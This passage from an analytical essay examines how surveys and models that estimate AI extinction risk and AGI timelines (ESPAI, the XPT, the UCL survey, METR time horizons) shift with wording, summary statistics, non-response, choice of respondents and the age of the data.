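Morris explains that these judgements are so unstable because people usually treat a tiny probability as zero, but give it too much weight once they are asked to think about the event. The institute planned to test whether top forecasters with good incentives can make very small estimates that are consistent with one another, and whether those estimates are accurate in simulated worlds where the truth is known. It was also testing comparisons, in which a forecaster says whether a risk is higher or lower than, for example, the risk of a lightning strike. Comparisons spare forecasters from inventing a number, but they bring back the suspected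 cause of the drop in the XPT follow-up, since someone still has to choose which risks to compare.

Some advocates of the precautionary principle argue that if forecasters can't distinguish 0.001% from 0.000001%, governments should treat the smaller figure as if it were the larger. Stan Pinsent, commenting on the same post, thought forecasters probably err mostly by overestimating, because people rarely think about one-in-a-hundred-million events and will write 0.001% when they mean something far smaller. If so, the precautionary rule would add caution to estimates that already tend to be too high.

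Pinsent also suggested asking for the order of magnitude first, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, then for a more exact figure within that range. Respondents could afterwards see what their answers imply and revise them. The list of ranges would still influence answers, because it has to begin and end somewhere, but it would give 1 in 50 and 1 in 50,000 equal prominence. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* recommends presenting a statistic in several formats at once. A questionnaire could do the same by displaying "5%, or 1 in 20" as the respondent types, which would give anyone who entered 5% to mean "almost impossible" a chance to notice the discrepancy.

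The ESPAI team could test the scale among researchers with little extra effort, since it already assigns different versions of its extinction question at random. To separate the two suspected causes, it could use four groups, which would answer in percentages or as "1 in X", with or without the list of rare events. Splitting the 2,637 people who answered an extinction question in 2023 evenly would put about 660 in each group, roughly as many as answered the loss-of-control version. Groups of that size would clearly show a tenfold drop in the median, even though that would be much smaller than the drop in the public survey.

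## How much does the choice of median, mean or threshold change the risk figure?

In the 2023 edition of ESPAI, 1,321 researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and 47% of the researchers answered 10% or more. Any of these three figures could serve as the headline.

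Replacing the median with the mean multiplies the odds by 3.7, while rewording the question changed the odds for the median by a factor of 2.1. Sampling error can't explain the gap between the mean and the median, because the 95% range around the mean runs only from about 15.0% to 17.4%. The mean was also higher than the median for Grace and colleagues' other three questions about catastrophe. The fourth column of the table gives the odds from the mean divided by the odds from the median.

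| Question | Median | Mean | Odds ratio | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 5% | 16.2% | 3.7 | 47% |
| The same, from inability to control AI | 10% | 19.4% | 2.2 | 51% |
| The same, from AI advances within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 3.2 | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" outcome of HLMI | 5% | 9.0% | 1.9 | 38% |

### Why the mean is so much higher

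Suppose ten researchers put the risk at 0%, 1%, 1%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 40% and 80%. The median is 5%, the mean is 16.2%, and four of the ten answered 10% or more. The mean can be much higher than the median because answers can be at most 5 percentage points below this median but up to 95 points above it. Here, the two highest answers contribute 120 of the 162 points in the total.

Each figure is sensitive to different changes in people's estimates. If the person at 80% moves to 30%, the mean drops to 11.2%, while the median and the share at 10% or more stay the same. If two of the people at 5% move to 10% instead, the median doubles to 10% and the share rises from 40% to 60%, but the mean increases by only one percentage point.

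The real mean, 16.2%, doesn't depend on a handful of extreme answers. Half of the 1,321 respondents answered 5% or less, so they contribute at most 2.5 percentage points to it, and the other half must have averaged at least 27%. Even if the highest 5% of answers were all 100% and an analyst discarded them, the mean of the rest would be 11.8%.

### When each figure is useful

The median is the best of the three for describing a typical researcher, because extreme answers and typing errors hardly affect it. But the medians for several outcomes may not add up to 100%, so anyone who needs a probability for every outcome can't simply use them. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives medians of 10%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% for the five long-run outcomes of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), from best to worst. These add up to 60%, although each person's answers had to add up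 to 100%. The means add up to 99%, short of 100% only because of rounding.

The mean suits an official who is comparing expected losses and has no reason to trust one respondent more than another. Suppose a safeguard would certainly prevent a catastrophe and costs a tenth of the damage the catastrophe would do. It is worth buying if the catastrophe is more than 10% likely. The official should therefore buy it, because the mean is 16.2%, though using the median would lead them to refuse.

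Giving every answer equal credence is a strong assumption, though. If the people who answered 80% were overconfident or misread the question, the mean gives their mistakes a lot of influence. The geometric mean of odds would reduce that influence, but it doesn't give a usable result when anyone answers 0%, and in 2022 a quarter of respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes a 0% chance.

A threshold share shows how many respondents consider a risk large enough to matter. In the example, 47% would consider the safeguard worth its price. This helps an official who wants to know whether only a fringe is concerned, but it treats answers of 11% and 90% alike, and somebody has to choose the threshold. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 5% chance, 38% gave it at least 10%, and about one in ten gave it at least 25%. Depending on the threshold, a writer could truthfully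 report that most researchers, over a third or about a tenth are seriously concerned.

### How round numbers hide changes of opinion

Statisticians call the clustering of answers on round numbers heaping. The 58% and 38% in the last example imply that about 20% of respondents gave an answer of at least 5% but less than 10%, and most of them presumably wrote exactly 5%. When the answers are sorted from lowest to highest, this group runs from about the 42nd percentile to the 62nd. The median stays at 5% as long as the 50th percentile falls among those who wrote 5%, so opinion can shift a long way without changing it.

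AI Impacts also uses the median's stability to defend the survey. Even if the least worried respondents had dropped out before the extinction questions, the true median would be no lower than the present 45th percentile, which is 5%, the same as the reported median. This is a good answer to the worry about dropouts, but it also means that the median would stay the same through many real changes of opinion.

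Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median probability given to "extremely bad" outcomes stayed at 5%, while the mean fell from 14% to 9% and the share answering 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. The fall in the share is more than four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. If about a dozen of the 559 respondents in 2022 had answered 10% instead of 5%, that year's median would have been 10%, and the 2023 survey would have appeared to show that researchers had halved their estimate of the risk.

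An earlier change in the opposite direction did not affect the median. According to AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023), the share of respondents who gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 50% chance rose from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022. The median was 5% in both years.

The surveys don't clearly show that researchers became less worried between 2022 and 2023. The mean answer to the broad extinction question went from 15.7% to 16.2%, and the mean for loss of control went from 20.5% to 19.4%. Only 149 and 162 people answered these questions in 2022, so the surveys could have missed a small change, but a five-point fall like the one for "extremely bad" outcomes would probably have shown up in the broad question. The cause of the fall in the "extremely bad" figure is unknown. It probably wasn't the wider choice of publication venues in 2023, since Grace and colleagues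 found that respondents from the original two venues held very similar opinions to the full sample.

### "At least 10%" or "more than 10%"

When many people answer exactly 10%, the share counted at a 10% threshold depends on whether it includes them. In the invented sample, 40% of respondents answered at least 10%, but only 30% answered more than 10%.

The survey paper describes the same figures in two ways. Its abstract gives the share of respondents who saw "at least" a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, while its section on extinction describes the chance as "greater than 10%". The results for loss of control show that "at least" is correct. The published share for that question is 51.4% and the median is 10%. If 51.4% of respondents had answered more than 10%, the median would also have been more than 10%. The paper doesn't report the share who answered more than 10%, but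 it must be lower than 51.4%. DailyAI, a news site, repeated both phrases on one page.

The same kind of check reveals a probable error in the 2024 preprint. An appendix compares respondents by how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. In one table, 71% of those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" gave more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 41% gave more than a 10% chance to an extremely good one. Those shares require a median above 10% for extremely bad outcomes and no higher than 10% for extremely good ones, but another table gives the same group's medians as 5% and 15%, respectively.

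Swapping the 71% and the 41% removes both contradictions. It also brings the combined share for the people who had thought most and least about the subject to about 38%, the same as in the full sample. According to the preprint, people who had thought more were "substantially more likely" to give extremely bad outcomes a high probability (71%, against 34% of those who had thought little). If the 71% and the 41% were swapped by mistake, the real difference is only 41% against 34%.

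### "Half of AI researchers"

The best-known threshold share comes from the 2022 question about loss of control. At least half of the 162 respondents answered 10% or more, since the median answer was 10%.

In March 2023, the historian Yuval Noah Harari cited this result in a *New York Times* essay with Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology. Stuff's *Hold your AI horses, experts warn* (2023) quotes their version, and BroBible's *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go* quotes one that Harris gave in a talk. According to Sundin's *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, the physicist Max Tegmark wrote another in *Time*. Every version had "half" and "10%", but the rest of the claim varied.

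| Version | Half of whom | Cause | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey question | 162 respondents | Inability to control AI | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment |
| *New York Times* essay | Over 700 academics and researchers | Future AI systems | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment |
| Harris's talk | AI researchers | Inability to control AI | Extinction |
| Tegmark in *Time* | AI researchers | AI | Extinction |

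The figure of 700 refers to the 738 people who answered any part of the survey. The team never showed most of them the question. Grace explains in the AI Impacts FAQ that the team assigns many questions to random subsets of respondents so that it can ask more questions without making the survey too long. Sundin objected that the response rate was 4%, because the team contacted 4,271 researchers and got 162 answers, but that figure is misleading because it counts participants who never saw the question. A random subset is a fair sample of everyone who took part, but those people may differ from the researchers who declined.

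With only 162 answers, a share near 50% has a margin of error of about eight points in either direction. But when 661 people answered the same question in 2023, 51.4% of them gave a probability of at least 10%, so "half" was a good estimate for the people who take this survey.

Sundin also complained that Harris and the others had chosen the extinction question with the higher median, when the broader question had a median of 5%. That objection is stronger, but the difference looks smaller when measured by the share of respondents who answered 10% or more. In 2023 those shares were 51% and 47%, though one median was still twice the other, so "nearly half" would have been fair for either question. Grace had suggested in 2022 that the medians might differ only because opinion was close to the divide between 5% and 10%, and the similar shares support this. "Half" is harder to defend for "extremely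 bad" outcomes, where the 2023 share was 38%.

The same survey could have produced a headline that researchers who think AI will probably go extremely well outnumber those who think it will probably go extremely badly by more than two to one. Sundin points out that 110 of the 559 people who divided their probability among the five outcomes in 2022 gave an "extremely good" outcome at least a 50% chance, compared with 50 who gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least that chance.

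Grace summarizes the results as a median of at least 5% in every version of the question, which avoids choosing between 5% and 10% and has been true in all three editions from 2016 to 2023. The FAQ adds that a 5% chance within 100 years, or from loss of control alone, implies at least a 5% chance overall. The summary is a sound lower limit on the median respondent's view, but it is a modest claim, since it stayed true while the mean for "extremely bad" outcomes fell by more than a third.

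### What happened to the 5%

When the 2023 results came out in January 2024, the headlines were mostly about the 5% figure. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* correctly reported that half of respondents predicted a probability of 5% or more, but other articles changed the figure's meaning.

*Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* (Felton, 2024) called 5% the "mean prediction" for extinction or disempowerment, both with and without the 100-year limit. The means were 14.4% with the limit and 16.2% without it, so the article made researchers look about a third as worried, on average, as they were. IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) called 5% an "average estimate", which most readers will take to be the mean, though some people use "average" for the median.

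Zeff, in *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*, described a 5% chance that AI "will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". The 5% is the median from one question, but loss of control comes from another, whose median was 10%. Like Harris and Tegmark, Zeff left out disempowerment. AI Impacts concedes that "risk of extinction" can be misleading shorthand, partly because extinction may bring to mind different causes than disempowerment does.

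Threshold shares are just as easy to misread. Semafor's *Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* reported that nearly 58% of researchers "agreed that AI could trigger catastrophic consequences". The 58% is the share who gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 5% chance. It undercounts those who think such an outcome is possible, since at least 64% of respondents gave it a probability above zero. The word "agreed" also suggests that the 58% expect a catastrophe, though many of them considered one unlikely.

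Some writers still use the older share. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It*, attributes the 48% for "extremely bad" outcomes to a 2022 survey of 738 conference attendees. Only 559 people answered that question, and the survey team had chosen them because they had published at the conferences, whether or not they attended. The 2023 survey got almost five times as many answers, and the share fell to 38%. The median was 5% in both years, so a reader who checked only the medians would have no reason to suspect that the 48% was out of date.

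## Whose forecasts are counted, and how much does it matter?

ESPAI's figures come from researchers who had published at leading AI venues and chose to reply. Other groups give much lower or much higher probabilities of catastrophe. The last column of the table shows each group's odds divided by the odds from the XPT's superforecasters.

| Group | Year | Outcome | Cause | Time limit | Median | Odds ratio |
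|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction | AI | 2100 | 0.38% | 1 |
| XPT AI experts | 2022 | Extinction | AI | 2100 | 3% | 8 |
| ESPAI authors | 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | AI | 100 years | 5% | 14 |
| AI safety leaders | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Any | 2100 | 25% | 87 |

Only the first two rows can be compared fairly, because the superforecasters and AI experts answered the same question in the same months. ESPAI respondents could count disempowerment as well as extinction. The safety leaders' question did not mention AI, and one leader wrote that most of their probability came from indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. The odds ratio of 87 therefore reflects differences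 in the event and the year as well as differences between people.

Two other surveys show more clearly how much the choice of respondents can matter. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, asked US adults and the staff of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, about the same milestone. Of the adults, 39% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 91% of the staff, an odds ratio of 16.

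The other survey, reported in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), used a version of ESPAI's question about extinction or disempowerment. The respondents were an audience at Harvard, whose mean answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the researchers in ESPAI (an odds ratio of 5.3). The audience had chosen to attend, which probably explains much of the gap. But the organisers had also added a phrase to the question and offered ranges instead of a blank space, and AI had advanced for more than two years between the surveys. These differences may have affected the answers too.

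The safety leaders are a self-selected group too. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a million is unlikely to spend a career on it, and so unlikely to be invited to the summit. The lowest of the 59 published answers was 5%, the same as ESPAI's median. The middle half ranged from 14% to 50%, and nine people answered 70% or more, which helped raise the mean to 34%. The organisers acknowledge that leaving out people who did not consent to publication adds another bias. One critic guessed that the invitees represent about 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk.

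Even surveys of the same small field can disagree. AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* lists a 2021 survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, of whom 44 replied. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that the future will be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended. At about the same time, another team got 75 replies from an overlapping set of organisations. The median was 10%, even though the question also covered misuse of AI, which should have raised the answers.

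The mix of employers explains some of the gap between the two surveys. Five people in the first survey said they worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and their median was 70%. Only one person in the second survey named that employer. Without the institute's staff and the people who named no employer, the first survey's mean falls from 40% to 28%, but its median falls only from 30% to 26%. Most of the gap between the medians must have another cause. It may be the second survey's list of possible answers, which had 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%.

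No group's forecasts clearly deserve the most weight. AI researchers understand the technology, but *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many of them know little about the core concepts of AI safety. Safety leaders know those concepts well, but they joined the field partly because they found the arguments about AI risk convincing. Superforecasters have proven records, though mostly on questions that resolve within a few years.

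### Disagreement within each group

The gap between superforecasters and AI experts is the XPT's best-known result, but the disagreement within each group is much larger. For 2100, the AI experts' median of 3% is about eight times the superforecasters' median of 0.38%. Among superforecasters alone, the highest answer was 100 billion times the lowest answer above zero.

That range depends on just two people, those who gave the lowest and highest answers. The middle 90% of answers is a more robust measure. For superforecasters and AI experts together, it runs from about 1 in a million to 37%, or 5.6 orders of magnitude. The gap between the two groups' medians can account for only a small part of that spread.

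The 5.6 steps leave out the seven people who answered exactly zero. Zero has no logarithm, so an analyst has to drop such answers or replace them. One published chart plots them at 1 in a quadrillion. That value is as arbitrary as ESPAI's 100,000,000 years for "never", but here the choice matters more. Using 1 in a quintillion instead would widen the full range by three steps, even though the answers were the same. Dropping the zeros removes the firmest sceptics. The zeros are 6% of the answers from 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts, so including them would lower the bottom of the middle 90% from 1 in a million to zero. Medians and quartiles avoid the problem because they depend only on the order of the answers.

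The logarithmic scale also makes some disagreements look more important than they are. Estimates of 1 in a million and 1 in 100 billion are five factors of ten apart, though few governments would treat them differently. Almost any government would treat 10% and 90% differently, yet the scale places them less than one factor of ten apart. But the AI experts also disagree widely on an ordinary scale. Apart from two outliers, their answers for 2100 run from about 1 in 1,000 to near certainty, while the two groups' medians differ by less than three percentage points.

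The ratio between the two groups' forecasts depends on the year. The experts' median is 8 times the superforecasters' for extinction by 2100, 37 times for extinction by 2050 (1.1% against 0.03%) and 200 times for extinction by 2030 (0.02% against 0.0001%). A writer could cite any of these ratios to describe how much more worried the experts are.

The figure also depends on which subgroup is counted. The organisers scored participants partly on how well they predicted one another's forecasts. The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure had a median of 0.088% for 2100, less than a quarter of the full group's. Superforecasters were sceptical partly because they doubted that transformative AI would arrive by 2070. In a follow-up survey, they gave extinction a 0.225% chance, which rose to 1% when they assumed that AGI or similarly transformative AI would arrive by then. That is still below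 the experts' 3%, which doesn't depend on this assumption.

About 42% of the XPT's experts in all fields had attended a meetup of effective altruists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that has long treated AI as a major risk. Attending a meetup doesn't make anyone's forecast wrong, but the two groups differed in more than their knowledge of AI.

### The 85% who did not answer

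In the 2023 edition of ESPAI, 15% of the researchers whom the team reached took part, and 38% of those gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 10% chance. Let u be the share of the other 85% who would have done the same. The share in the whole invited population is then

0.15 × 0.38 + 0.85 × u.

The share of all invitees who would answer 10% or more could be anywhere from about 6%, if none of the people who didn't reply would have done so, to about 91%, if all of them would have. Narrowing this range requires some assumption about the people who didn't reply. Inviting more people wouldn't help if the response rate stayed the same, because the width of the range equals the share who didn't reply.

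Neither extreme is believable, so a more useful question is how much non-respondents would have to differ from respondents to change the headline figure. Among respondents, 58% gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 5% chance. The median for the whole population would drop below 5% if fewer than 49% of non-respondents would have done the same, because (0.50 − 0.15 × 0.58) / 0.85 ≈ 0.49. A difference of nine or ten percentage points would therefore be enough to lower the median below 5%. Raising it to 10% would take a larger difference, since more than 52% of non-respondents would have to answer at least 10%, compared with 38% of respondents.

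A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) thought that the many researchers who seem unconcerned about the dangers of AI might not have opened the survey, and that their answers would have lowered the median. At least one researcher, Thomas Dietterich, read the questions and declined to answer, according to Scientific American.

#### Evidence for a narrower range

AI Impacts argues that few people could have decided whether to take part based on the questions about extinction, because the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 15% of those who looked at the survey left without answering any questions. They had seen at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. If the subject were driving many sceptics away, more of them should have left when they reached it.

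Respondents who had thought little about the subject gave the same 5% median, so enthusiasts did not produce the result. Only 10.3% of respondents called the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines a particular interest, which puts a rough upper limit on the share who work on AI safety. Even if all of them were among the 38% of respondents who gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 10% chance, removing them would still leave (0.38 − 0.103) / (1 − 0.103), or 31%, of the remaining respondents at or above 10%.

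The evidence about sceptics who didn't respond is thinner. In 2024 the team let people who declined the survey say why, and two of the 12 who did mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from such research. Suppose a sixth of all non-respondents stayed away for that reason and none of them would have answered 10% or more. If everyone else resembled the respondents, the share of the population answering 10% or more would be 33% instead of 38%. But 12 volunteers can't represent tens of thousands of people. AI Impacts also concedes that "don't have time" may reflect an opinion, since someone more worried about AI might have found the time.

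Grace and colleagues compared respondents with non-respondents on demographic details they could look up and found that most groups responded at similar rates. Women, however, responded at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. Correcting for this would change little because women were only about a tenth of the population. Even if the share of women answering 10% or more were 20 points lower than the share of men, the overall figure would fall by less than one point. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates responded at 84% of the average rate. They expected HLMI sooner and had higher medians for extinction or disempowerment, so correcting for their lower response rate would make the survey's results slightly more alarming.

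These comparisons make a figure near 6% or 91% very unlikely. They can't rule out a ten-point difference between respondents and non-respondents with the same demographic profile, which would be enough to move the median. AI Impacts suggests paying some people much more than the usual $50 and measuring the effect. If the reluctant researchers who accepted the larger payment gave answers similar to everyone else's, there would be much stronger evidence for the 5% figure.

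#### A larger survey with a lower response rate

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) published a survey of 4,260 AI researchers in 2025. It has 53% more respondents than ESPAI's 2023 edition, so its margin of sampling error is smaller, at about 1.5 points in either direction for a share near 50%, compared with 1.9 for ESPAI. But AI Impacts puts the UCL survey's response rate at 4%. Without assumptions about the people who didn't reply, the share of everyone contacted who holds a given view could fall anywhere in a range 96 points wide, compared with 85 for ESPAI.

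AI Impacts also says that the UCL team wasn't transparent about how it chose whom to invite, apparently excluded 20% of completed surveys, and doesn't appear to have reported any effort to reduce or measure non-response bias. AI Impacts runs the rival survey, so these criticisms are worth checking against the UCL paper, but the difference in response rates is large enough to matter even if they are wrong.

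The two surveys have produced nearly opposite headlines. Karanam, a member of the UCL team, titled a piece on its survey *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. ESPAI's results appeared under headlines about a 5% chance of extinction. Both could be accurate, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about other things. To find out whether the two samples disagree, someone would have to ask both the same question.

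### Who gets onto a list

Collections of personal p(doom) figures have no response rate. They include only prominent people who have stated a number in public.

People who repeat a forecast can drop or misstate its time limit. In September 2026, Anthropic's head of alignment science wrote on X that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". CBS News left the time limit out of its headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that such numbers sound scientific but have no data behind them, then described this one as the chance of destruction by 2030, although the decade ends in 2036. A list that records only ">10%" would place this estimate next to others that cover a century or have no time limit.

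Many sceptics never appear on lists of forecasts because they won't give a number. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has said only that extinction from AI is less likely than extinction from an asteroid. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of current AI methods, has called extinction "pretty unlikely". Whoever compiles the list can leave them out or invent figures for them, and either choice affects the result.

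Suppose 11 well-known people have opinions about the risk. Five would say 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 50%, and the other six would say less than 1%, so the median is below 1%. If five of the six sceptics decline to give a number, the median of the remaining six estimates is 17.5%, although nobody's opinion has changed.

The XPT avoided this problem by requiring sceptics to give numbers too. The philosopher David Thorstad, pressed for an estimate, once put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 0.00002%, which astonished many readers. At least a tenth of the XPT's superforecasters put the probability of extinction by 2100 even lower. Public lists rarely include estimates like these, which are common when everyone in a group has to answer.

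Forecasts can also be biased downward, because people who fear that a high number will make them look like cranks may give a lower one in public. One person familiar with the field admitted to giving uncharacteristically low probabilities when talking to people who might be put off by high ones. Someone compiling forecasts cannot know how often this happens.

Lists of AGI dates have similar weaknesses. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) tabulates predictions by "leading AI experts", including 2028–2030 for Geoffrey Hinton and 2027–2029 for OpenAI's Sam Altman. It cites "various statements" for Hinton's dates and a blog post for Altman's. Neither entry has a probability, so readers can't tell whether the range covers the years when AGI is most likely or the years by which it is nearly certain.

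#### Reviews that combine surveys

Careful reviews also have to choose whose forecasts to include. 80,000 Hours compares the years by which five groups give AGI a 25% chance of arriving, and sets out each group's strengths and weaknesses. The years are 2026 for the leaders of AI companies, 2027 for Metaculus, about 2029 for Samotsvety, about 2032 for published AI researchers and 2047 for the XPT's superforecasters. The review warns that the definitions differ, and it doesn't calculate an average. Its author puts "some weight on all the groups", and giving them equal weight would produce a mean of about 2032. Leaving out the superforecasters would move the mean to 2028 or 2029, and leaving out the company leaders instead would move it to about 2034.

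A simple mean would also treat the groups' views as independent, which they often aren't. The XPT's background material on AI risk included seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%. If those numbers influenced the AI experts, whose median was 3%, then the XPT and the earlier surveys are not fully independent, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

### How old the answers are

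The 80,000 Hours table also mixes forecasts made in different years. The superforecasters' forecast is from 2022, and two others are from 2023. The table lists 2027 for Metaculus, based on a forecast from January 2025, but the text of the same review gives 2029 as of February 2026. A reader who relies on the table will think Metaculus forecasters expect AGI two years earlier than they do.

A survey's age can matter as much as any choice in the analysis. ESPAI's combined date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 editions, from 2060 to 2047, while the two question formats gave dates 17 years apart. Yet old editions stay in use. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, published in February 2025, describes ESPAI as a survey of thousands of researchers but gives the median date of 2061 from the 2016 edition, which had 352 respondents. The edition with thousands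 of respondents gave 2047.

Even the 2023 edition is no longer the latest. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the 2024 results, and its subtitle ends "sooner than we thought", which suggests that the forecasts moved earlier again. Articles that quote 2047 as what AI researchers expect are therefore using a superseded edition. The 2024 answers were themselves at least ten months old before anyone outside the team could use them, since AI Impacts was still promising the results when it published its FAQ on 31 October 2025.

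The UCL survey is about as old. The team collected its answers in the summer of 2024, before the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer (Tech Brew, *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*, 2025). Newer surveys don't always replace the old figures. In one, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development (Sandle, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, 2026). That is an opinion about policy, and it can't be converted into a probability of catastrophe.

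The order of the groups can also change with time. Superforecasters were far more sceptical than AI experts about extinction in 2022, but they aren't always more sceptical about AI. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panelists when AI will succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median superforecaster gave even odds by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037. These were different people from the 2022 participants, and they were answering a question about capability, so the result doesn't show that superforecasters now worry more about extinction. But readers can't assume that the 2022 ranking holds for a forecast made today.

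On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to the benchmark that the question used. Panelists who answered in April could not have considered that result.

Forecasters who follow the field closely can revise their dates even faster. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, whose dates were the earliest in the group, gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would exist before 2029. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. By 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected it in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They revised their forecasts after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the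 past. A compilation that used their August figures would have been out of date within three months.

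## Are forecasts built from models less sensitive than surveys?

Survey respondents can answer "20 years" without explaining why, but a forecast built from a model comes with its assumptions, so a reader can change one and recalculate the date. Many current forecasts start from the time horizon, a measure devised by the evaluation group METR. It is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes at a given success rate. AI systems usually finish these tasks much faster than people do, so the time horizon is not how long a system can work alone.

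METR's 228 tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the group estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve for each AI system that relates its chance of success to that time. For a task of length t, the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h₅₀)^β),

where h₅₀ is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which p(t) is 80%, or h₅₀ × (1/4)^(1/β).

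To get a date from the trend, assume that the horizon keeps doubling every d months. Going from a present horizon h to a target H then takes

T = d × log₂(H/h).

In May 2026 METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. A working month is about 167 hours, or 54 times as long, so the horizon would have to double 5.75 times to reach it. That would take 23 months, until April 2028, if the horizon doubles every 4 months, and 40 months, until September 2029, if it doubles every 7 months.

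### Changing one input at a time

The forecast date depends on the logarithm of the present horizon, so an error in the horizon shifts the date relatively little. If the true horizon is half the published one, the date is one doubling time later. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) used this to defend the method, noting that a tenfold error would shift the date by only about two years. But the wait is proportional to the doubling time, so a doubling time 20% longer makes the wait 20% longer.

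The table changes one input of the calculation in each row.

| Change | Wait, 4-month doubling | Wait, 7-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| None (80% success, 167 hours) | 23 months | 40 months |
| Present horizon ten times shorter | 36 months | 64 months |
| 50% success, with a horizon of 16 hours | 14 months | 24 months |
| Target of a working year (2,000 hours) | 37 months | 65 months |
| Target of 125 working years | 65 months | 114 months |

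The 16 hours in the third row is the longest horizon that METR considers reliable with its present tasks. The gap between horizons at different success rates can be wider than this row suggests. METR's horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 were 12 hours at a 50% success rate and about 1 hour 10 minutes at 80%, a gap of 3.4 doublings.

Neither success rate is obviously the right one. METR (2026) notes that some work isn't worth automating below a success rate of 98%. But measuring the time horizon at 99% would take around 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, which is more than the whole current set.

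#### Fitting the curve

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake that had made its fitted curves too shallow. The correction cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, which delays the forecast date by one to two months. In a sensitivity check published that month, METR (2026) found that other reasonable curves would lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise 80% horizons by up to 100%.

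In one of the tests, METR altered the results for Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. Without the occasional failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve dropped more steeply and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

#### Timing the humans

The human times are uncertain too, especially for the long tasks that matter most to the forecast. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, it had timed people successfully on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the other 26 lengths are estimates. METR's check suggests that a fifth of such estimates are wrong by more than a factor of four. Correcting for this noise might lower the 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 by about a third, though the reduction could be anywhere from nothing to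 60%.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests how this uncertainty affects the trend. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between human testers would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to about five months of growth at a 4-month doubling time. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

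This is expected, because multiplying every horizon by the same number moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. Such an error could have arisen if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, but ErnestScribbler had no data to test this.

Some ways of using the human results give nonsense. The post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* got its figure, about 840,000 years, by measuring Claude against METR's human baselines. It warns readers not to over-interpret the figure and concludes that the baselines need to be better.

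#### Choosing the tasks

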